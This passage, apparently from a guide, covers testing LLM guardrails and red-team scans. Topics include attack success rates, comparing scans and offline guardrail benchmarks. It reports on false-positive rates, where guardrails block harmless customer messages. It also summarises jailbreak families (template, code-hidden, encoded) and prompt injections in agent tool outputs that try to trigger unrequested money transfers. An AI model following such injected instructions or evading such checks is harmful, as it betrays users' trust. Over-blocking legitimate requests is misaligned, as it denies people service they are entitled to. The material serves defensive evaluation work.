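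In a scan, the fixed set is the scanner's list of prompts, and the wider population is other attacks like them. That population doesn't include everything an attacker might try. The 3/n bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the scan's, but an attacker looks for prompts that work. A scan can come back clean even if an attack from a family it didn't test succeeds every time.

A persistent attacker can still be likely to succeed when the bound is low. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The dealer would need to know whether anything stops a user from trying that often.

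### When two scans can be compared

The dealer may want to know whether a new guardrail has helped, or which of two models to buy. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. The scans being compared must therefore use at least the same probes, detectors, thresholds, scanner version and method of turning replies into a rate.

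Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one, both against Llama 2 13B Chat, but these percentages can't establish which method is better because they were measured differently. For their own method, they generated 392 replies to each harmful request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if that reply was harmful. For the established method, they generated one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures two-year survival on the new treatment and three-year survival on the old one.

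Repetition alone can greatly raise the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, without any jailbreak and at a high temperature. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. The best jailbreak that Chu and colleagues tested on this model scored 88% on a similar count, although with a different detector. Most of the jailbreak's apparent effect may therefore have come from the number of attempts.

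garak's users can run into the same problem. garak always reports hit@k for the full number of replies, so a scan with ten replies per prompt will tend to show a higher figure than one with five. The tester can set garak to report hit@5 for both. The target's temperature should match as well. In another experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the success rate for single replies stayed at about 20% over most settings, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the temperature.

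The tool that calculates garak's overall score prints a checksum, a short code for checking whether two runs match, to help users keep to one version and configuration. According to garak, scores with different checksums are "definitely not comparable". The tools for processing results are also meant for reports from their own version of garak, according to its *analyze* documentation.

Two scans that use the same detector may still not be comparable, because the detector may make more mistakes on one target's replies than on the other's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail on exactly 50% of attempts and the detector is 80% accurate on each, yet the scan reports a failure rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. To produce these results, the detector must catch 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flag 16% of its safe replies,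 while catching 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flagging 30% of its safe replies. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case, in which Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their detectors often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful reply but rarely made this mistake with other models.

A comparison of a bare model with a guarded application is especially prone to this problem. In the earlier example, the attack success rate was 20% for the dealer's bare model and 4% for the application. A detector with a specificity of 0.95 should flag about 5% of replies even if the application never fails, so a result of 4% suggests that the detector raises fewer false alarms on the application's replies. This is plausible because many of those replies are the same preset message, and a detector that classifies it correctly once will do so every time. The 16-point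 difference could therefore partly reflect a difference in false alarms. To check, the dealer would need to measure the detector's errors on each target separately, which Chouldechova and colleagues recommend for any such comparison.

Chance can also produce a difference between two scans. According to NIST, two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. The dealer might therefore show that the new guardrail helps against the scan's 60 prompts, but not that it helps against similar attacks in general. Comparing the results prompt by prompt makes sense because both scans used the same prompts, and some are much harder to resist than others.

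With detailed logs, the dealer can repair some bad comparisons. If the default detector changed between two scans, the dealer can rejudge the stored replies from both with a single detector. This isn't possible if the dealer kept only the percentages.

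## How are guardrails tested offline?

Suppose the dealer wants to add an input guardrail and is choosing among three products. An offline test can compare them before the dealer connects one to the chatbot. The tester writes down what the guardrail should block, collects and labels harmful and harmless messages, runs each product on all of them and counts its mistakes. The tester then chooses a threshold for blocking and measures the guardrail's delay and running costs.

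### The policy and the examples

Testers set the policy first because the labels depend on it. *GuardSet-X* (2025), which presents a test set based on safety policies from several fields, criticises earlier sets for relying on ad hoc lists of risks. The same risk can also have different implications in different fields. A question about starting a car without its key is routine in a car dealer's workshop, but a general-purpose guardrail might classify it as a planned theft.

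The test set needs harmless messages as well as harmful ones. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested a range of models on the same 1,400 or so items from seven public test sets, about half of them harmful. Hu prompted two general-purpose LLMs, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to act as moderators. They caught 92.5% and 92.3% of the harmful items, so they would have looked about equally good on a test set with only harmful items. But Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and Llama flagged 85%.

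Some of the harmless messages should look harmful. Otherwise, a guardrail that blocks every message containing the word "kill" would have a false positive rate of zero in the test, even though it would block a customer who asks how to kill the engine when the start button jams. XSTest, a public test set by Röttger and colleagues, contains 250 harmless prompts of this kind and 200 harmful ones for contrast. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.8% on XSTest for a guardrail called Arbiter, which would be 12 of the 250 harmless prompts.

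Röttger and colleagues chose prompts for XSTest that were likely to cause mistakes, so a guardrail's false positive rate on XSTest doesn't show how often it would block ordinary customers. The dealer should also collect ordinary messages, ideally real ones with the personal details removed, and report the two false positive rates separately.

A test also needs enough harmless messages to measure the false positive rate precisely. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of a phishing filter with a false positive rate of 1%, which sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human reviewers. If the true rate is 1.5%, the reviewers get 750. Measuring a rate of 1% with a margin of error of half a percentage point would take about 1,500 harmless messages. With only 60, the true rate could still be as high as 5% even if the filter flags none of them, by the same calculation as for a scan without hits.

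### The labels

People can label the messages by hand, or the tester can reuse the labels from a public test set. Hu reused public labels and checked 150 of them by having two LLMs relabel the items according to each source's own policy. The LLMs' agreement with the existing labels was 0.89 and 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This high agreement shows only that the labels fit the policies of the people who made the test sets, so the dealer would still have to relabel any message that the dealer's own policy treats differently. It helps if two employees do this independently, because their disagreements often reveal gaps in the policy.

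### Running the guardrail

The guardrail then flags or allows each message, with four possible outcomes. A harmful message is a true positive if flagged and a false negative if allowed. A harmless message is a false positive if flagged and a true negative if allowed. These outcomes are the four cells of the earlier table of NVIDIA's results, and they are used to calculate the guardrail's recall, precision and false positive rate.

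Sometimes the guardrail returns an error instead of a verdict. The live application will then have to either block the message or let it through. The test result is more realistic if the tester counts the message as blocked or allowed, according to what the application would do, than if the tester leaves it out.

OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* automates this part of the work for the company's guardrail software. The tester supplies a file in which each line contains a text and the guardrails it should trigger. In one of OpenAI's examples, a message containing an email address should trigger the check for personal data but not the moderation check. The tool compares these expectations with the guardrails' verdicts and calculates precision, recall and F1. It also saves the result for every item, so the tester can read the misses.

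The tool divides guardrails into three stages (pre-flight, input and output), and OpenAI recommends testing one stage at a time, since a test of several needs labels for every guardrail in all of them. Each stored example for the prompt injection guardrail is a whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls. In OpenAI's sample, a user asks about the weather, and the agent looks it up but also tries to transfer money, which the guardrail should flag. The dealer could write similar examples in which the chatbot sends an email the customer didn't request.

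### Choosing a threshold

Many guardrails calculate a score and flag a message if the score reaches a threshold. A guard model (an LLM trained to classify messages) can supply a score even if it answers only "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) explains how this works for Meta's Llama Guard, whose first output token is its verdict. The model calculates a probability for each option before it outputs the token, and the tester can use the probability of "unsafe" as the score.

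Suppose one of the dealer's candidates gives these scores to ten harmful and ten harmless messages:

- Harmful: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30, 0.12
- Harmless: 0.75, 0.50, 0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 20% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 30% | 75% |

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more customers. A ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one. Here the harmful message scores higher in 87 of the 100 possible pairs, so the area is 0.87. A perfect guardrail would have an area of 1, and one that scored messages at random would have an area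 of about 0.5.

OpenAI's tool has a benchmark mode that compares different LLMs as the model behind a guardrail and draws ROC curves. It also reports precision at set levels of recall. In the example, a dealer who required 90% recall would have to accept 75% precision.

The best threshold depends on how common harmful messages are and how much each kind of mistake costs. Hu uses a formula for this to compare models, and it works for thresholds too. If π is the share of messages that are harmful and a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm, the average cost per message is

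$$\text{cost} = (1-\pi) \times \text{false positive rate} + \pi \lambda \times (1 - \text{recall})$$

Suppose 1% of the dealer's messages are harmful. If a miss counts 10 times as much as a false alarm, the weighted error is 0.06 at a threshold of 0.8 and 0.31 at a threshold of 0.3, so the higher threshold is better. If a miss counts 100 times as much, the weighted errors are 0.60 and 0.40, and the lower threshold is better. The same reasoning can favour a guardrail with poor recall. One of Hu's models, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of the harmful items but rarely raised false alarms, and it was the preferred choice when at most 5% of the content was harmful.

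The tester should choose the threshold on one set of examples and measure the results on another. Otherwise the threshold may fit quirks of the examples it is tested on, making the results look better than they should. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, does this strictly. The researchers set the threshold on a separate collection of legitimate replies, allowing at most three false alarms (a rate below 2%), and fixed this rule before they collected the test data.

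*ConformalGuard* uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the false positive rate without assuming how the scores are distributed. Suppose the dealer has the scores of 99 harmless messages and wants a false positive rate of at most 1%. The guardrail then flags a new message only if it scores higher than all 99. If a new harmless message comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of ranking highest. The guarantee does not cover recall, and it no longer holds if customers start to write different kinds of messages.

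Treating the score as a probability and blocking anything above 0.9 would be simpler but risky. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guard models it tested, yet their confidence scores were less reliable. Hu found all six general-purpose models overconfident. An adjustment called temperature scaling reduced the error in their confidence by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It makes a threshold easier to interpret but leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it cannot improve the ROC curve.

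### Security, efficiency and utility

Wang and colleagues propose judging guardrails on three criteria: security (how well they stop attacks), utility (how rarely they block harmless messages), and efficiency (how much delay and computation they add).

Two metrics for security are the pass guardrail rate and the attack success rate, but an offline test can measure only the pass guardrail rate. The false positive rate measures utility.

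On efficiency, Wang and colleagues measure the extra memory that the guardrail takes up on graphics processors, the chips that run most LLMs, and the extra delay:

$$\text{extra delay} = \text{average response time with the guardrail} - \text{average response time without it}$$

The measured change in response time can be negative. Suppose an input guardrail takes 0.2 seconds, the dealer's model takes 3 seconds, and the guardrail blocks 10% of messages before they reach the model. The average response time falls from 3 seconds to 2.9, although every customer whose message gets through waits 0.2 seconds longer. If the test consisted mostly of attacks, the guardrail would block many more messages and the average would fall further. The dealer should therefore measure delay on ordinary messages. OpenAI's tool times the guardrail directly, with 50 samples by default, which is enough to estimate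 a typical delay but too few to reveal a long wait that affects one customer in a hundred.

Wang and colleagues sort attacks into five families. People write manual jailbreaks, algorithms refine optimisation-based ones, and other LLMs write generation-based ones. Implicit jailbreaks disguise the request, and multi-turn jailbreaks spread it over a conversation. A guardrail may work against only some of these. For example, some early guardrails flag text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Wang and colleagues describe this method as useful only against optimisation-based attacks that leave unreadable text in the prompt. A single recall figure for all attacks can hide such gaps, so testers should report recall for each family.

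In those experiments, no guardrail was best on all three axes. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and also found large differences in how they traded misses against false alarms. The models remained vulnerable to attacks that encode the request.

### Fourteen guard models on 79,331 samples

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), the largest of the recent comparisons, tests 14 open-source guard models on 79,331 samples from four public datasets. It ranks them by recall, on the grounds that missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content. Alibaba's Qwen Guard had the highest recall, 83.97%. Some larger models did much worse, and the largest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, missed 75% of the harmful samples.

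Of the 79,331 samples, 35,938 (45%) were harmless, so the study can measure false alarms as well. The paper does not list false positive rates, but they follow from its recall and precision figures:

| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 | 84% | 69% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 | 77% | 75% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 | 69% | 77% | 25% |
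| ShieldGemma | 2 | 45% | 82% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | 12 | 33% | 79% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 20 | 25% | 81% | 7% |
| Imaginary guardrail that flags everything | – | 100% | 55% | 100% |

The paper's confusion matrices, which show each model's true and false positives and negatives, imply higher false positive rates for most models (such as 26% for ShieldGemma). The matrices do not match the paper's other tables, which agree with one another.

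Qwen Guard's high recall came with many false alarms. A ranking by recall means little without the false positive rate, since a guardrail that flagged everything (last row) would come first. It would also have an F1 score of 0.71, higher than eight of the 14 models.

Qwen Guard's result depends partly on how its "controversial" label, which sits between "safe" and "unsafe", is counted. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have lowered recall from 84% to 47%, raised precision from 69% to 89%, and reduced the false positive rate from 46% to about 7%. GPT-OSS Safeguard has the same false positive rate, but Qwen Guard would still have had nearly twice its recall, so Qwen Guard's advantage doesn't come only from a lower threshold.

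All the harmless samples came from one dataset of web passages, RealToxicityPrompts. An automatic tool, Perspective API, had scored these texts for toxicity, and Harsh and colleagues labelled a text harmful if its highest score was above 0.5. More than half of the dataset's 67,521 texts scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so a slightly different cut-off would have reversed many labels. Raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers Qwen Guard's precision from 90% to 43% and raises its recall from 76% to 90%, although its verdicts stay the same. The order of the top models did not change, which supports the ranking but not the individual percentages.

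Qwen Guard also raised false alarms on texts that were not borderline. The published figures imply that it flagged about a quarter of the texts with toxicity scores of 0.3 or less. But those scores also reflected how each passage continued, and the study tested guard models only on the prompts, so some labels may depend on text the models were not given. Passages from the web are also a poor substitute for messages to a car dealer.

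RealToxicityPrompts also supplied 85% of all the samples, so it largely determined the overall recall. Llama Guard caught 22% of the harmful texts in that dataset but 92% of those in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It missed 88% of profanity and only 19% of violence. Llama Guard's 14 hazard categories don't include profanity, so many of these misses reflect a difference in policy. That explanation works less well for GPT-OSS Safeguard, which was given policies written for the study's categories and still missed 64% of violence.

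Model size appears to have been a poor guide to recall in this test. Harsh and colleagues describe an "inverse correlation" between size and performance, but the correlation they report is slightly positive (0.21) and, with only 14 models, could easily be due to chance.

### A comparison on three open datasets

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a smaller test with a better range of harmless messages. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, made it in partnership with NVIDIA, which sells guardrail software and had several models in the comparison. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently.

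Each model classified 7,232 prompts. Of these, 5,083 came from ToxicChat, which contains messages that real users sent to a public chatbot. About 7% of those messages are toxic. Another 1,699 prompts came from WildGuardTest, which mixes synthetic and human-written examples, and the remaining 450 came from XSTest. The test covered only prompts, so it did not measure how well the models check replies.

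The main result for each model is its F1 score, averaged over the three datasets with equal weight. This keeps ToxicChat from dominating, but it gives each XSTest prompt about 11 times the weight of a ToxicChat prompt. F1 also depends on the share of messages that are harmful. A guardrail with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% would have an F1 score of about 0.65 on ToxicChat and 0.86 on XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are harmful. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports recall and specificity, the share of safe prompts that the guardrail allows. Some models caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more safe ones. Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guardrail is best, and suggests favouring specificity for consumer chat and recall for uses such as medical tools.

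To measure latency, Artificial Analysis sent each model 450 prompts, one at a time, after 20 uncounted warm-up requests. It ran nearly all the models on its own powerful processors but could reach OpenAI's moderation model only over the internet, so that model's times are not quite comparable with the rest. Sending one request at a time also doesn't show how much a guardrail slows down when it receives many requests at once. Artificial Analysis notes that an application can often run an input check alongside the main model, while an output check may have to delay the reply until the check finishes.

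Guardrails that take a written policy are harder to compare because someone has to write the policy. Artificial Analysis gave Google's ShieldGemma a broad guideline that went beyond the four types of harm Google advertises for the model. The choice of guideline may matter a good deal, since published results for the ShieldGemma family conflict. ShieldGemma versions missed about half of the harmful items in the tests by Hu and by Harsh and colleagues, but *TRACE* found far more false alarms than misses. The tests used different examples, and perhaps different instructions.

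According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the dataset, with the same label mapping, metric, threshold policy and testing software. The page also marks scores from guardrails trained on the test's own dataset. Hu reports this overlap for two guard models, WildGuard and Aegis, each of which shares its name with one of the seven test sets. The dealer can use published comparisons to draw up a shortlist, but should make the final choice by testing the guardrails on messages their developers have never seen.

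## Does an offline score hold once the guardrail is in use?

Suppose the dealer picks a guardrail that caught 90% of the harmful messages in the offline test and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. After a month, the dealer reads the blocked messages and finds that almost all came from ordinary customers. The test may still have been accurate, because harmful messages are much rarer in live traffic than in most test sets. But the guardrail may also do worse on live messages than on test messages, and the test's labels or settings may not match the dealer's.

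### Harmful requests are rare

On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, this guardrail would flag 900 harmful messages and 20 harmless ones, a precision of 98%. If one live request in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests would include 1,000 harmful ones, and the guardrail would catch 900 of them. It would also flag 2% of the other 999,000, producing 19,980 false alarms. Only 900 of the 20,880 flagged requests would be harmful, a precision of about 4%.

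If π is the share of requests that are harmful, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

With a recall of 90%, this gives:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision if the false positive rate is 2% | Precision if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 83% | 99% |
| 1% | 31% | 90% |
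| 0.1% | 4% | 47% |

The 47% in the last row also appears in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deception. Because operators rarely know what share of cases are attacks, the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible shares. It also suggests limiting checks to high-stakes moments, when a larger share of cases are attacks. The dealer could run a strict check on emails the chatbot is about to send and a looser one on ordinary questions.

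Even if the guardrail caught every harmful request, precision would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8% if it still flagged 2% of the harmless ones. *PromptShield* (2025), which presents a guardrail against prompt injection, therefore prioritizes a low false positive rate.

Precision also depends on which harmless messages the test contains. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a classifier with an area under the ROC curve of 0.88. When 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, it still raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 12% if the harmless runs were all ordinary and 4% if they were all difficult cases.

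A guardrail can raise a false alarm at several points during one agent task. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen guardrails that check the outputs of an agent's tools for prompt injection. One of them flagged 3.5% of the harmless outputs but would have stopped 12.4% of the tasks, because a task produced three or four outputs on average. If the dealer's chatbot looks up a car, a price list and a calendar before it books a test drive, the false positive rate per booking matters more than the rate per output.

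### Live messages differ from test messages

Developers often divide each dataset in two, train a classifier on one part and test it on the other. The two parts share a source and therefore a style, so the test may be easier than live traffic. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect of this shared source using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 examples. The classifiers were trained on the activations of LLMs, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a message. With the usual method, the classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996. When Fomin trained it on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out, the area averaged over all the examples was 0.912. Across the four LLMs compared, the area fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

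For six datasets, Fomin reports the accuracy of the Llama classifier both ways:

| Dataset | Share harmful | Accuracy after training on the same source | Accuracy with the whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |

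The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little. The Enron result should worry anyone who runs a business chatbot, because the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% on a dataset made up entirely of harmless office emails.

This may be partly because a classifier can score well by recognising where a message came from. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so the source alone determined the label. Fomin trained another classifier to name the source, and it was right 97% of the time. The dealer could create the same problem by taking all the harmless test messages from customer chats and all the harmful ones from a public collection. A guardrail might then separate them by length or spelling. Including some harmful messages written in the style of the dealer's customers would make it harder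 to pass the test this way.

Testing a classifier on a held-out dataset still tests it only on published material. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and on 145 new prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest drop in accuracy, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

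The drops in accuracy are hard to interpret because the two sets had different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were, so any model that tended to allow prompts would do worse on the new set. Young also reports each model's accuracy on all the harmful prompts combined, which lets us estimate how many each model caught in each set. The ranges for these estimates cover every possible result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

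| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% | 34% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87% | 42% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51% | 25% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard reflect worse detection, since both missed far more of the new attacks. Llama Guard caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so almost all of its drop comes from the different mix of prompts.

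A cleaner experiment changes only the form of the requests. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama Guard 100 harmful requests in plain English, and it blocked 72% of them. They then disguised the same requests with three kinds of attack. Llama Guard blocked 50% of those wrapped in a template, 20% of those hidden in program code and 12% of those that were encoded. With only 100 requests the percentages are rough, but the drops from 72% are much too large to be chance.

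The researchers' own guardrail, AdaptiveGuard, is designed to detect messages unlike its training data. It measures how far each message lies from typical safe and unsafe examples, treats distant messages as unfamiliar and uses them to update itself. In their tests it found unfamiliar attacks with a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8%. That precision will also fall if such attacks are rare in live traffic, and a harmless message in an unusual dialect might look unfamiliar too. The dealer could still use a count of unfamiliar messages as a warning that the traffic no longer resembles the test set.

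A guardrail can also misjudge harmless messages from a new source. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a prompt-injection guardrail that had an F1 score above 0.98 on test examples from its own dataset but wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security topics from other public collections. Training on more harmless prompts that resembled attacks nearly eliminated the false alarms on specially written examples, but many remained on the prompts from other collections. Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts, so a third is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. The result still suggests that anyone who retrains a guardrail on invented messages should test it on real ones.

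### The labels may follow another policy

Suppose a public test set labels 100 messages harmful, but the dealer would let the chatbot answer 20 of them. On those messages, a guardrail that followed the dealer's policy perfectly would have a measured recall of 80%. One that blocked all 100 would have a recall of 100%, although it would be worse for the dealer. Conversely, if the test set labels questions about prices harmless but the dealer wants them blocked, every such question the guardrail correctly blocks will count as a false positive.

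Some of the misses in Young's study may be disagreements of this kind. One published example of the new prompts is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away information). Many companies would be happy for a chatbot to answer that.

A test can also include inputs that a guardrail wasn't built to catch. Fomin's collection includes both requests for harmful content and prompt injections. A prompt-injection guardrail from the company ProtectAI caught none of the harmful requests. Llama Guard caught 97% of the harmful requests but only 27% of the injections hidden in documents and other outside data. A single recall figure for both types of input would depend mostly on the proportion of each, much as Llama Guard's recall in the 14-model comparison depended partly on the amount of profanity.

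Once the dealer has relabelled such messages, the stored verdicts are enough to recalculate the scores without running the guardrail again.

### The guardrail may have trained on the test

If a guardrail's developers trained it on a public test set, its score on that set is weak evidence of how well it handles other messages. Young suspects that some guard models were trained this way but points out that their lower scores on new prompts don't prove it, since the new prompts could have been harder.

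Liu has more direct evidence for one guardrail, PIGuard, whose developers published its training data. That data includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA, a public test set of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. Liu set each guardrail's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless examples. PIGuard then caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, more than any other guardrail. It caught 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent uses tools such as email and banking.

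PIGuard was not trained on the exact attacks behind the 95.1%, because Liu used only the test half of BIPIA's attacks. Including the training half raised the score only to 97.9%. Both halves came from the same generator, and their attacks sit in the same kinds of emails and tables, so removing exact duplicates from a test set would not have exposed the problem.

Liu also checked whether training on an attack's wording is enough for a guardrail to catch it in a tool's output. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, InjecAgent, but as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside the output of an online shop's tools. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. Training on the wording apparently had not helped, although nine attacks are a small comparison group. Horizon-Labs' guardrail, which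 did best on both of Liu's agent test sets, had trained on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the test sets.

Only two of the fifteen guardrails have enough published information for this kind of check, so *Benchmarks & Model Cards* probably leaves some contamination unmarked. A tester can avoid contamination by using examples newer than the model. Liu did this with Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends six months before the release of AgentDojo. When prompted to act as a guardrail, the model caught 55% of the AgentDojo injections, which it can't have memorised. The dealer can do the same with messages written after the guardrail's release.

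### A score belongs to a configuration

Two published tests of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails from 2026 report false positive rates of 0% and 98.4%. The first comes from a blog post by zihaoliu, in *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, and the second from Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, which presents a competing tool. They tested very different things:

| | zihaoliu | Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless inputs | 241 questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a zombie process in Linux | 188 safe agent actions, mostly from software development |
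| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Instructions to the model | Allow educational questions and harmless double meanings | Decide whether an agent's action is safe |
| False positives | 0 (0%) | 185 (98.4%) |

In both tests, the guardrail relied on an LLM's verdict. The user supplies that LLM and can rewrite its instructions, so NeMo has no false positive rate of its own. zihaoliu's instructions explicitly allowed the kind of question in the test, which makes the finding of zero false positives less surprising. With 241 questions, the true rate for similar ones could still be about 1.2%.

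Yang attributes the 98.4% to NeMo being designed for chatbots, not for checking an agent's actions, and rules out a tuning problem. Another result in the same paper casts doubt on this explanation. When Yang gave the actions directly to DeepSeek-V3, with a short prompt and without NeMo, the model wrongly flagged 3.2% of the 188 safe actions and missed 1.7% of the dangerous ones. The model could therefore tell safe actions from dangerous ones, so the fault probably lies in the instructions or in how Yang connected the model to NeMo. The guardrail missed none of the dangerous actions, but that is expected when it blocks nearly everything. The published results do not show whether the model judged the safe actions to be dangerous or the software misread its answers.

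Neither number would help a dealer who uses a different model and different instructions. In Fomin's experiments, the same Llama model caught between 11% and 93% of the injections hidden in outside data, depending on which of four prompts it was given. The prompt that caught 93% also flagged 91% of one set of harmless emails. Some guard models are less sensitive to the prompt. Across the seven templates Young tried, accuracy varied by only 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard-8B but by 20.7 points for ShieldGemma-2B.

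How the application passes text to the guardrail can also change the results. Tool outputs often contain field names and other markup. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in recall. Another guardrail, Sheltron, accepts a tag for the text's source. On tool outputs from simulated customer-service tasks, its false positive rate was 85.6% with the tag "other" and 4.4% with the correct one. The dealer should therefore test on the exact text that the application sends to the guardrail, captured from the application itself.

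### What an offline test can establish

The false positive rate is the easiest figure to carry over to live use, because customers are not trying to trigger the guardrail. In Liu's study, the guardrails with the most false alarms on AgentDojo tended to have the most on the customer-service tasks (rank correlation 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). For recall at a fixed false positive rate, the correlation was only 0.28 and could have been chance. The harmless text used in the test still has to resemble the text the guardrail will check in use. One of ProtectAI's guardrails flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 67% of tool outputs from the customer-service tasks.

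The dealer can measure the false positive rate on a random sample of real messages without labelling them all. If the guardrail flags 30 out of 1,500, an employee only has to read those 30 to count the false alarms. If attacks are rare, almost all 1,500 messages are harmless, so dividing the number of false alarms by 1,500 gives a good estimate of the rate.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, this sample would contain only one or two attacks, too few to measure recall. Recall has to be measured on a collection of attacks, and the result applies only to attacks like those. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports 73% precision and 69% recall for a guardrail on difficult examples written for the test, and warns against reading either figure as a rate for live traffic without a separate sample of that traffic.

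An offline test also shows how changing the threshold would affect a guardrail's results, and whether any threshold would work. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes how well a guardrail ranks attacks above harmless prompts from how well it blocks attacks when only a few false alarms are allowed. On AgentDojo, for example, PIGuard caught about 74% of the injections at its default threshold but flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 1% of harmless outputs reduced the share of injections caught to 2.1%, so no threshold would have made it useful there.

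A threshold chosen for one version of the guardrail may not suit the next. Shire and Kim trained the same model five times, changing only the random starting point, and the best thresholds for the five copies ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. If the dealer's supplier retrains the guardrail, the dealer should choose the threshold again.

Offline tests work well for comparing versions of a guardrail because every version can receive the same messages. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that its developers keep updating while it is in use. They test it against new threats using examples built from live traffic, and track its results on six public test sets to check whether updates have harmed its general performance.

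The dealer can do the same on a smaller scale by comparing two versions on the messages where they disagree. Suppose the old and new versions give different verdicts on 20 of 1,000 test messages, and the new version is right on 15. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so the update has probably helped on messages like these. The five new mistakes are still worth reading, since one might involve a question customers ask every day.

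## What happened when one chatbot's guardrails were tested both ways?

NVIDIA has scanned a chatbot protected by its guardrail software and has also tested some of the same guardrails offline. The chatbot, a sample application called the ABC bot, answers employees' questions about an imaginary company's handbook and policies. NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* reports garak scans of the bot in four configurations. The scans date from December 2023 and the bot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, so the numbers are historical. But NVIDIA used the same model in its offline tests, which makes the two sets of results easier to compare.

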